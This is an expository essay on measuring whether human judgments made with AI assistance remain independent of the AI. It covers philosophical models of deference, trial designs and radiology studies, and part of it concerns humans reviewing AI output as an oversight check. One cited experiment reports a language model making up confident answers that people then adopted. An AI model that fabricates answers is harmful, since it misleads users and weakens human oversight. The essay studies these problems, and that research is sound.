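# Measuring whether AI-assisted human judgments remain independent of the assisting AI

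## What it means for an AI-assisted judgment to be independent

People increasingly use AI to help them judge work. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspect regions, and a programmer reviews code alongside a model's comments. Some people are employed to check one AI system's output with the help of another. In each case, a person gives the final verdict and others treat it as a check, but how effective a check it is depends on how independent the person's judgment is of the AI's.

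Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject answers written by an AI model. For each answer, the reviewer sees a second AI's verdict and reasons. The second AI judges one answer correct, and the reviewer approves it. If a manager already knows the second AI's verdict, does learning of the approval give the manager any more reason to think the answer is correct?

A reviewer's approval of an answer may or may not be an independent judgment. The reviewer may have worked through the answer and would have rejected a faulty one, or may have just read the word "correct", noticed nothing odd and clicked. The record shows a single approval in either case.

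*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) contains a small real example. Four reviewers used the same AI-written critique to rate a paper from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it final ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8 after the rebuttal. The new ratings are closer together, though four ratings of one paper prove little. Even if more evidence confirmed the difference, it could have two explanations. The critique could have helped all four reviewers see what mattered, or it could have influenced them all to give similar ratings. One of the four went back to the manuscript and raised the concern that the critique itself could be biased.

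The question also matters legally, because Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can produce an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. An approval that only repeats the AI's verdict fits that description, because it appears to be a second check but adds nothing to the AI's own.

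### Terms

An *assisted judgment* is a verdict, rating or estimate that a person gives after seeing an AI's output on the same case. An *unassisted judgment* is one that a person gives on the same kind of case without seeing any AI output. The *ground truth* is the correct answer for a case, as far as anyone can know it. Studies often have to use a *reference standard* instead, which is a set of labels that can itself be wrong. An *echo* is agreement with the AI that is equally likely whether the AI is right or wrong. *Added information* is what someone who already has the AI's output can learn about the ground truth from the human judgment.

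*Anchoring* occurs when a value that a person saw first shifts their final judgment toward it more than the value's reliability justifies. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who had seen 10 answered 25 percent, and those who had seen 65 answered 45 percent. The wheel's number had no bearing on the question, so it should not have influenced the answers at all. Anchoring is harder to detect with an AI's output because the output usually has some bearing on the case, so a person who moves toward it may be moving too far or by the right amount.

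*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The AI Act names it and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. Ghanem (2026) cites this review in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and test software.

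*Over-reliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Unlike anchoring and automation bias, which happen in a person's thinking, these are outcomes that anyone with the right answers can count. An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why researchers separate results by whether the AI was right. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on 76 questions that it had answered incorrectly, a gain that could easily be chance. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The questions came from a subset on which confidence was low, so the AI was wrong far more often than in ordinary use.

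Over-reliance on AI advice in a single case does not prove that a reviewer is biased. An adviser who is right 85 percent of the time will sometimes mislead even a person who uses the advice well. For the same reason, whether the AI influenced the reviewer is a separate question from whether the reviewer's verdict is worth having, but people use the word "independent" for both.

### Three meanings of independence

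A verdict is *causally* independent of the AI if it would have been the same had the AI's output been different. Finnur Dellsén's *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* describes a closely related idea, that an expert is autonomous about a claim to the extent that other people's attitudes to it do not directly influence the expert's own. Dellsén's example is a doctor giving a second opinion who knows the first diagnosis, and may well believe it all things considered, but sets it aside and reports what the symptoms and test results alone suggest.

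The word "directly" matters when an AI gives reasons along with its verdict. If the AI's assessment says "the proof fails at line 12", a reviewer might look at line 12, see the failure and reject the proof. Without the AI, the reviewer might have missed the failure, so the verdict is not causally independent in the strict sense. But the reviewer has not taken the AI's word for anything, and is autonomous by Dellsén's standard, which allows for arguments that the expert evaluates personally. An experiment that varies the AI's output and measures whether verdicts change will group this reviewer with one who obeys the AI, unless it separates the AI's verdict from its reasons.

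Setting aside a known verdict may also be harder than it looks in the example of the doctor. Ghanem thinks people become less independent of a machine with more exposure to it, and that the order matters, because someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view tends to miss what the machine missed.

A person's judgments are independent of the AI's in the *error-based* sense if the person is no more likely to err on cases the AI gets wrong than on cases it gets right. Engineers have long cared about this kind of independence because a backup that fails at the same time as the main system is a poor backup. It is a property of a particular person and AI together, so the same reviewer can be independent of one AI but not of another. Whether they are independent can also depend on the mix of cases.

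Two judges can fail this standard without any contact, simply because some cases are hard for everyone. Imagine an AI and a reviewer who answer the same yes-or-no questions and never see each other's answers. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each judge errs on 5 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones, or 20 percent overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 20 percent of 20 percent of the questions, which is 4 percent. In fact both are wrong on 0.25 percent of the easy questions and 12.25 percent of the hard ones, an average of 6.25 percent. Ghanem, following a model by the software researchers Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, writes the general rule for an AI that makes errors and a checker who should catch them:

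P(error escapes both) = (AI's average error rate) × (checker's average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together from case to case. In the example it is the extra 2.25 percent. It is positive when both judges find the same cases difficult, or when the reviewer reads the AI's verdict first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies AI systems that oversee other AI systems, gives limits on how often two overseers can both be wrong. The upper limit is the error rate of the more accurate overseer. The lower limit is the product of their error rates, unless their errors are negatively correlated. For two judges who each err 20 percent of the time, these limits are 20 percent and 4 percent. Knowing each judge's accuracy does very little to show where in that range a pair falls.

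A verdict is independent in the *informational* sense if it adds information about the truth beyond what the AI's output provides. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) tests for this by comparing cases that look alike to an algorithm. If the human predictions are related to the actual outcomes within that group, the human knows something that the algorithm does not; if they are unrelated, the human has added nothing. A person can pass this test despite being less accurate than the algorithm overall. The paper reports evidence that emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding carried information that a standard risk score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate. Physicians can talk to the patient, and the score's nine inputs do not capture that conversation.

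### How the meanings come apart

Consider a reviewer who knows that the AI is right 85 percent of the time. When the reviewer's own reading is inconclusive, the reviewer goes with the AI. When a source document plainly contradicts the AI, the reviewer overrules it. Had the AI answered differently on the inconclusive cases, the verdicts would have been different as well, so this person fails the causal standard, and deservedly so if that standard is the one in force. The approvals are still worth something, because some of the AI's wrong answers would not have received one. (Whether such a person is "anchored" at all is in dispute; Collins thinks not.)

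A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin is fully independent of the AI, both causally and in their errors. The AI's output cannot change the result, and the coin is wrong in half the cases whether the AI is right or wrong. But the reviewer's judgments are useless, so these two kinds of independence are valuable only when the reviewer has some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

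The last case is a person who works without the AI but learned the subject from the same flawed sources as the AI. If both picked up the same mistake from a textbook, they will both get it wrong. Ghanem recounts a well-known experiment from the 1980s in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Hiding the AI's output from a reviewer therefore makes the reviewer's judgment causally independent of the AI, but it doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

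How much such a person adds depends on how complete the overlap is. Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) gives an extreme example. Millions of people can tell a chicken's sex by the way it struts, and one person can tell by the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. The millions say a certain chicken is male, and the lone person says it is female. Even if the millions have never met, their verdicts count as only one, because they all get the same birds wrong. Real overlap is seldom so complete. The reviewer in the arithmetic above also had trouble with the questions that were hard for the AI, but would still add a great deal of information by rejecting about two thirds of the AI's wrong answers.

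### Goldman's argument about followers

The informational meaning has a precise form, which comes from philosophy rather than from research on AI. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman considered a layperson who hears two experts disagree and might look at how many other experts agree with each. He thought that if one of the two is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, having a thousand followers does not make the guru's opinion more credible. He compared it to a rumor, which does not become more credible when more people repeat it if they all heard it from the same source and accepted it uncritically.

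The followers believe exactly what the guru believes, so they are right as often as the guru is. A track record would show them to be as reliable as the guru, even though their beliefs add nothing to the guru's.

Goldman showed this with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The weight of a piece of evidence for a claim is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. In the reviewer's case the claim is "this answer is correct". The AI's verdict of "correct" has a certain weight. The weight of the AI's verdict and the reviewer's approval together is the weight of the AI's verdict multiplied by one further ratio:

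P(agrees | AI right) / P(agrees | AI wrong)

The numerator is the chance that the reviewer agrees when the AI is right, and the denominator is the chance that the reviewer agrees when the AI is wrong. A blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the approval is no evidence about whether the AI is right. Goldman points out that the ratio is also 1 if the chance of agreeing is 0.8 or 0.4, as long as it is the same whether the source is right or wrong. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Agreement is evidence that the AI is right only if the ratio exceeds 1, and it is evidence that the AI is wrong if the ratio is below 1.

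Some cases, mostly Barnett's, show how the ratio behaves:

| Reviewer | Agrees when AI is right | Agrees when AI is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI blindly | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Rolls a die; copies the AI, but reverses its answer on a six | 83% | 83% | 1 |
| Copies the AI, then finds and corrects half of its mistakes | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Works alone, finds the same questions hard as the AI does | 83% | 31% | 2.7 |

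A reviewer who rolls a die to decide when to overrule the AI, and so overrules it on one case in six, adds no information about the correct answer for someone who already has the AI's output, because the AI's right and wrong answers are equally likely to be overruled. Yet this reviewer would seem independent to a supervisor who looked at the override rate, and would be right far more often than not if the AI is good.

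Suppose the AI's verdict of "correct" is right 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. An approval with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or about 89 percent. Even ten approvals with a ratio of 1 would leave the probability at 80 percent.

The ratio has to be computed among cases on which the AI gave the same verdict, because Goldman's argument concerns one particular output. Suppose a reviewer approves all 100 answers without reading them. The AI calls 80 of the answers correct, and 76 of those verdicts are right. It calls the other 20 incorrect, and 10 of those verdicts are right. The reviewer therefore agrees with the AI on 76 of the 86 cases it got right and on 4 of the 14 it got wrong. This gives a ratio of about 3 over all 100 cases, but the ratio is exactly 1 within the 80 that the AI called correct.

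### The reply: followers who filter

Goldman's critics have mostly objected to his picture of the follower, since few people simply copy a guru's beliefs. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argues that the principle behind the example is not generally true and that the formal argument depends on an unjustified assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's case of the weather forecaster. Sensible people repeat a certain forecaster's predictions because they know the forecaster's record. They may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting. Their trust therefore gives a stranger some evidence that the forecaster is reliable, even though they would repeat the prediction whether it was true or false.

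Another critic, Jennifer Lackey, distinguishes followers who merely repeat a source from followers who stay alert. Alert followers consider how reliable the source is, watch for signs of trouble and compare the claim with what else they know. Barnett applies the distinction to a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If the copier checks the answer and would catch an error half the time, the shared answer is more likely to be right than one that nobody has checked.

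There is less disagreement on the second point than it seems. Goldman himself wrote that a person may reach a belief through a source without uncritically reflecting it. The person may hear the source's reasons, think of objections that the source never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Such a person would have rejected some of the source's errors, which is what raises the ratio above 1. Both sides can therefore keep the formula and accept that a dependent judge adds evidence if they can filter out some errors.

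Coady's well-informed admirers are a harder case. Barnett replies by separating two pieces of information, the copier's judgment of the classmate and the copied answer. If we know that the copier vetted the classmate and judged her reliable, we have a reason to trust her answers. But that reason would be just as good if the copier had fallen ill and never sat the exam, so the copied answer adds nothing. This seems right, and it weakens Coady's reply where AI assistance is concerned. A hospital that adopts a tool after careful testing gives outsiders a reason to trust the tool. Once they have the test results, though, a doctor's agreement with the tool's finding on one patient adds nothing unless the doctor would have objected to some of its wrong findings.

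A filter must also reject false claims more often than true ones. Coady extends his argument to rumors. He says people pass on what they find plausible, so a rumor that has spread widely has survived many small tests. Alexandra (2014), reviewing the book in which Coady develops this view, accepts his point about judging experts but rejects the one about rumors. What people find plausible depends on what they already believe, so a group with shared false beliefs will pass on rumors that fit them. A reviewer who rejects whatever looks wrong has the same problem. They will catch the AI's clumsy errors but accept any that look right to someone with their training. If correct answers look wrong to them as often as mistakes do, their filtering does not make the accepted answers any more accurate.

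For many kinds of work, nobody has found out how often real reviewers filter an AI's output well. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) lists as an open question in scientific reviewing whether reviewers catch the AI's errors or pass them on.

### What a study has to observe

Testing causal independence requires comparing what people decide on the same cases under different AI outputs, or with and without any output. Because no one can judge a case twice as if for the first time, researchers either randomly assign people to conditions and compare the groups, or have each person commit to a verdict before seeing the AI's output. Neither method requires the ground truth, so causal independence is the only one of the three that researchers can study on questions to which nobody knows the answer. It also means that researchers can find strong influence without learning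 whether it did harm.

Measuring error-based independence requires the ground truth, or a reference standard good enough to replace it, and human verdicts both on cases where the AI is wrong and on cases where it is right. The limiting factor is the number of cases where the AI is wrong. If an AI is right 95 percent of the time, a study of 200 cases contains about ten AI errors, too few to show much about how people respond to them. Ghanem's measure partly avoids this problem by dividing the rate at which a checker misses the AI's own errors by the rate at which the same checker misses errors that experimenters planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker misses the AI's own errors more often than the planted ones.

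Measuring informational independence requires the AI's output, the human verdict and the truth for each case. It does not matter how the person reached the verdict or whether the AI swayed it. The analyst compares cases with the same AI output and checks whether, among them, the human verdict is still associated with the truth. The sample must again include cases where the AI was wrong, because the denominator of Goldman's ratio can be calculated only from those cases.

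A workplace that only logs its reviews has a record of the AI's output and the human verdict, but not of the correct answer. It can calculate how often people agree with the AI, but none of the three questions can be answered from that rate. Barnett notes that two judges who are each right five times out of six must agree on at least two thirds of yes-or-no questions, even if neither knows of the other.

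## Assigning evaluators at random to work with or without the AI

The most direct way to measure how an AI affects people's verdicts is to give it to some evaluators, withhold it from others and compare the results. Researchers who test software for reading X-rays and scans have worked out much of the method.

### The basic trial

Take the reviewer who approves or rejects an AI model's answers while a second AI's verdict is on the screen. A trial of that arrangement could run like this:

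1. Recruit reviewers similar to those who will do the real work, say 60 of them.
2. Choose 200 answers and establish which are correct. Run the second AI on all of them and store its verdicts.
3. Let chance pick 30 reviewers who will see the AI's verdicts. The other 30 work without them, with the same instructions, time and pay.
4. Have someone who doesn't know which group a verdict came from score it.
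5. Compare the groups with a measure and a statistical test that were fixed before the trial began.

Because evaluators are assigned at random, the groups differ beforehand only by chance, whether in skill, diligence or opinion of AI. The statistical test accounts for chance, so a difference too large for chance to explain can be attributed to the assistance. Researchers can also compare the unassisted group's judgments with the AI's stored verdicts to see how well people do alone on the answers the AI misjudges, and how often they would agree with the AI without its help.

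Blind scoring matters most when evaluators write their verdicts in prose and someone has to decide what counts as correct. For trials of software that marks suspect regions on medical images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), adds that the clinicians who establish the correct diagnoses should not also be readers. The readers cannot be blinded to their assignment because they can see whether they have an AI, so the trial may partly measure the effect of knowing that help is available.

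Conditions other than the AI can easily differ between the groups. Collins reviews an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. People without AI were more accurate than the assisted groups on cases the AI got wrong, and less accurate on cases it got right. But the unassisted group had 25 seconds per case, while one assisted group had 18 and the others had a mixture of 10 and 25. The extra time could explain some of the unassisted group's advantage on the cases the AI got wrong, especially since an earlier experiment by the same team suggested that people with more time reject more of the AI's wrong predictions.

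People who already use an AI may differ from people who don't in much more than the AI, so comparing the two groups is easier than assigning people at random but less reliable. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Moderate users agreed with the AI most, and both light and heavy users disagreed more. A heavy user may be a keen radiologist, a struggling one, or one who gets the difficult scans, and these radiologists would differ in accuracy even without the AI. Comparing the same radiologists before and after they got the AI isn't much safer, because the share of its positive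 findings that they rejected fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year, and the number of scans also rose.

In some trials, researchers randomly choose which evaluators to offer AI help and let those evaluators decide whether to use it. The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered help and everyone who wasn't. If the researchers drop evaluators who had the AI but never consulted it, the groups are self-selected again.

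### Letting each person work both ways

Comparing one group that works with the AI to another that works without it requires many people, because evaluators differ so much in skill that the differences can hide a modest effect of the AI. In a *crossover* design, each person works both with and without the AI, which removes most of that variation from the comparison.

In the version the FDA describes, the researcher splits the cases at random into two halves. In the first session, every reader reads half A without the AI and half B with it. In the second session, they do the reverse. Each reader then has an assisted and an unassisted verdict on every case.

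The design deals well with *order effects*, such as practice and fatigue, but less well with *carry-over*, which is a lasting influence of the AI on later unassisted work. Let *d* be the true gain in accuracy from the AI, *p* the change between sessions that has nothing to do with the AI, and *c* the change in an unassisted reading that comes from having seen the AI's output earlier. Then:

Measured gain on cases read without the AI first = d + p

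Measured gain on cases read with the AI first = d − p − c

Average = d − c/2

If the true gain is 6 points, practice adds 4 and carry-over adds 2, the two halves show gains of 10 and 0, which average 5. Practice cancels out, but half of the carry-over remains. On cases that the AI gets wrong, the true gain and the carry-over are both likely to be negative, so carry-over understates harm as well as benefit. It makes the unassisted verdicts resemble the assisted ones, which is a serious problem in a study of copying.

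The usual defence is a *washout*, a gap long enough for readers to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks, unless data justify another interval. A washout will do little about habits, such as always checking a region of the image that the AI often marked. Separate groups are safer when habits are the concern.

A quicker alternative is to record the evaluator's unassisted verdict and then immediately show them the AI's output. This needs no washout period, but it mixes the AI's effect with the effect of judging the same case twice.

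### The radiology experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used all of these designs in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, estimating the probability of each abnormality and saying whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI, CheXpert, estimated the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone. The experiment independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Radiologists had the X-ray in all four resulting conditions.

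Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice. Memory of a case therefore couldn't affect their results, but the results also couldn't be used to compare how one radiologist would read the same patient with and without the AI. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 patients in all four conditions over four sessions at least two weeks apart. That gap is shorter than the FDA's four weeks, but the researchers had evidence that it was enough. Radiologists' probabilities moved toward the AI's when its prediction was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The researchers found no sign that order affected accuracy, although radiologists became faster with practice.

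Five experienced chest specialists assessed every patient from the X-ray and the history, and the researchers averaged their probabilities to create a reference standard. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with this panel. The main results held when the researchers built the standard in several other ways.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history did bring their probabilities about 4 percent closer to the reference standard. A bonus for accuracy, also assigned at random, made no significant difference.

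The average effect of zero combines gains and losses. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. The AI also helped in cases where radiologists would have been unsure without it, and did harm where they would have been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there. The researchers attribute this pattern to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight overall, but also treating it as separate evidence even though it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. The second error is called correlation neglect.

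The AI influenced these radiologists, and a trial that recorded only their average accuracy would not have shown this. The radiologists' unassisted readings also added useful information to the AI's predictions. The researchers calculated that a statistically ideal combination of the two would be more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists, compared with 78 percent for the AI alone. The assisted radiologists were far less accurate than this combination. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct the errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI without a radiologist.

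### Why the AI must also work alone

The radiology result is puzzling only because the researchers had measured how the AI performed alone. That measurement would have mattered even more if the radiologists had improved.

Suppose a reviewer is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and an AI is right on 90 percent, with independent errors. Given access to the AI, the reviewer tosses a coin for each question, copying the AI on heads and working alone on tails. Accuracy rises to 80 percent. A trial with only an assisted and an unassisted group would show a gain of 10 points, and most readers would take it as a sign that the reviewer was using the AI well.

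The coin makes the verdicts more accurate, but it lowers Goldman's ratio, and the verdicts lose much of their value as a check on the AI. Alone, the reviewer agreed with the AI on 70 percent of the questions the AI got right and 30 percent of those it got wrong, a ratio of 2.3. With the coin, the figures are 85 and 65 percent, a ratio of 1.3.

A third measurement, of the AI alone, shows that the reviewer's 80 percent is well below the AI's 90. Someone who decides at random when to copy the AI will always score between their own accuracy and the AI's. To beat both, a person must follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong, or find answers that neither would have found alone. When the human and the AI together do better than either does alone, this is called *complementarity*. It is a demanding standard, and a person who fails it can still be useful. The coin-tossing reviewer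 fails it, but their approvals still carry a little information.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that had measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. The paper expressed each of 370 results as a standardized difference, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium-sized effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

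*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, uses AI agents to search for new papers and extract the results. It covers only generative AI, and by October 26, 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers. Much as before, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. For the other results, more than nine in ten, nobody can tell whether people used the AI well or just partly copied a better judge.

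People also gained much more from AI where the AI was stronger than the human. Partial copying would produce this pattern, but so would sensible reliance, and an average over experiments can't distinguish the two. The figures vary widely between experiments and mix accuracy with other outcomes such as speed and creative quality. The researchers checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

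An AI's overall accuracy is a coarse benchmark, so it helps to know how the AI does on each question. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers. The people were randomly assigned to answer alone or after seeing an AI's recommendation and explanation. On average, assisted people outperformed both unassisted people and the AI, but the gains came almost entirely from questions the AI got right. On every question it got wrong, assisted people did worse than people working alone. Assisted people achieved between 21 and 38 percent of the gain they would have made if they had always known whether to take the AI's answer or their own.

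The same method gave a more favourable result for conversation. In a second data set, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. They improved even on questions that the model could not solve on its own. Practice might account for some of this, since everyone had worked alone first, but Riedl and Weidmann found that the result held after they allowed for learning and fatigue. A reviewer who reads a fixed verdict and its reasons is in a position more like that of the 1,621 people.

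### Treating both people and cases as samples

The results of a trial are meant to apply to other reviewers and other cases. Ordinary statistical tests account for variation among reviewers but not among cases. If 100 reviewers all judge the same 20 cases, the trial produces 2,000 verdicts, but the result may depend on a few odd cases that another researcher would not have picked.

*Multi-reader multi-case* analysis treats both as random samples. In the commonest design, every reader judges every case with and without the AI, and a score such as accuracy is computed for each reader in each condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the standard model for these scores:

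score = μ + τ(condition) + R(reader) + τR(condition, reader) + ε

Here μ is the overall level and τ is the effect of working with or without the AI, which the trial is meant to measure. R is how good a particular reader is, and τR is how much more or less than average that reader gains from the AI. The error term ε includes the effect of which cases happened to be chosen. All the readers saw the same cases, so this effect is shared, and the model lets their errors be correlated. Otherwise, the analysis would treat each additional reader as independent evidence about the cases.

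Treating the questions as a sample can overturn a finding. In the experiment with 1,621 people, assisted people beat both benchmarks on two tasks about the sentiment of a text and one task of logical reasoning from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample, the result held for the two sentiment tasks but not for the LSAT task. The LSAT result may hold only for the questions the experimenters happened to use.

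Published results often leave out the data such an analysis needs. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules and found that every study had used the same readers and cases in both conditions, but none had reported results for individual readers and cases. The pooled confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

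A common recommendation is to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the conclusion is to apply beyond the people in the study. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* used 17 readers and 500 cases, half of them cancers.

### The cost of a good AI

An AI that is right 95 percent of the time is wrong on only about ten of the 200 answers, so overall accuracy can hide how reviewers do on those ten. Suppose that reviewers working alone are right on 70 percent of these cases, and that seeing the AI's verdict lowers this to 50 percent. This 20-point drop lowers overall accuracy by just one point, because it applies to one case in 20. If the AI also raises accuracy on the remaining cases from 85 to 95 percent, overall accuracy rises by a net 8.5 points. The trial looks like a success even though reviewers now miss half of the AI's errors, up from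 30 percent.

To see the drop, the researcher has to analyse the AI-wrong cases separately. The usual formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the 5 percent significance level, requires this many verdicts on AI-wrong cases in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 91

The total number of verdicts depends on how often the AI errs:

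| AI's accuracy | AI-wrong cases among 200 | Total verdicts needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 455 |
| 95% | 10 | 1,820 |
| 99% | 2 | 9,100 |

Each improvement in the AI makes the test more expensive. Going from 95 to 99 percent multiplies the cost by five.

These numbers are also optimistic, because the formula assumes that every verdict is independent. If thirty reviewers in each group all judged the same ten AI-wrong answers, each group would produce 300 verdicts, well over the required 91, but on only ten answers. Some AI errors are far more persuasive than others, so the drop in accuracy would vary from one answer to another. If the standard deviation of that drop were 25 points, the standard error of the average drop across ten answers could not be less than 25/√10, or about 8 points, however many reviewers took part. The study might just be able to detect a 20-point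 drop, but not a 10-point one.

One remedy is to fill the trial with cases that the AI gets wrong. The FDA permits researchers to add diseased or difficult cases but advises against selecting them by how the software performed. It also warns that readers who notice an unusual mix of cases may change how they read. This matters in a study of copying because reviewers who see the AI err on half the cases will learn a distrust that they would not have at work. Researchers can also plant errors in the AI's output, which lets them decide how many there are.

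### An experiment in which the AI was nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided having too few AI errors by choosing questions that their AI could rarely answer correctly. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make up an answer. They randomly assigned people to answer with or without access to the model. Everyone could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

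The table shows how often people declined to answer when there was no money at stake:

| Experiment | People in the whole experiment | AI's answer appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | On request, recorded | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | On request, recorded | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | On request, recorded | 32% | 2% |
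| 4 | 853 | Automatically, recorded | 35% | 1% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right (9.2 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for those without it). Because people were assigned at random, the unassisted group's score shows what the assisted group would have scored alone. So on at least 18 of every 100 questions, someone who would have been right ended up wrong or without an answer. Experiment 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without.

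Small payments made people a little more careful but left most of the AI's effect in place. In the last three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI somewhat less when they had the choice, and they got more answers right (14 percent instead of 7 in experiment 4). But with the AI present, they declined to answer at most 8 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for the paid groups without it in experiments 3 and 4.

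This is strong evidence that people's answers were not causally independent of the AI, but it cannot show whether they were echoing it. Because the AI was wrong by design, the experiments measured only one of the two rates in Goldman's ratio, the rate of agreement when the AI is wrong. They could not show whether the same people would have accepted correct answers just as readily or much more readily.

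The results also cannot show that access to AI makes people less accurate in general, or that following it was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice was not sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But participants could judge it only by what they remembered of the films, and many may have been unable to tell that it was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that it is untested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

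The experiments also sampled people much more widely than cases. Thousands took part, but they all answered the same six questions, which one particular model got wrong. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on those questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. People who copied every answer from one of these models might well have scored higher than people working alone.

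## Comparing agreement with the AI to agreement with the truth

The film questions showed only how people behave when an AI is wrong. Many other studies mix right and wrong AI answers but report a single figure for all of them, either how often people agreed with the AI or how often they were correct. Copying the AI's answers can raise both.

### Three groups of reviewers

In a hypothetical example, three groups of reviewers answer the same yes-or-no questions, and an AI answers 80 percent of them correctly. Unassisted reviewers never see the AI's answers and are right 70 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Copying reviewers see the AI's answers and agree with 90 percent of them, right or wrong. Selective reviewers check the AI's answers and agree with 92 percent of the right ones and 35 percent of the wrong ones. For simplicity, these rates are the same whether the AI answers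 yes or no.

| | Unassisted | Copying | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when AI is right | 70% | 90% | 92% |
| Agrees when AI is wrong | 30% | 90% | 35% |
| Overall agreement with AI | 62% | 90% | 80.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 74% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy on AI-wrong cases | 70% | 10% | 65% |
| Agreement ratio (Goldman's) | 2.33 | 1 | 2.63 |
| Chance that AI is right if reviewer agrees | 90% | 80% | 91% |
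| Chance that AI is wrong if reviewer disagrees | 37% | 20% | 67% |

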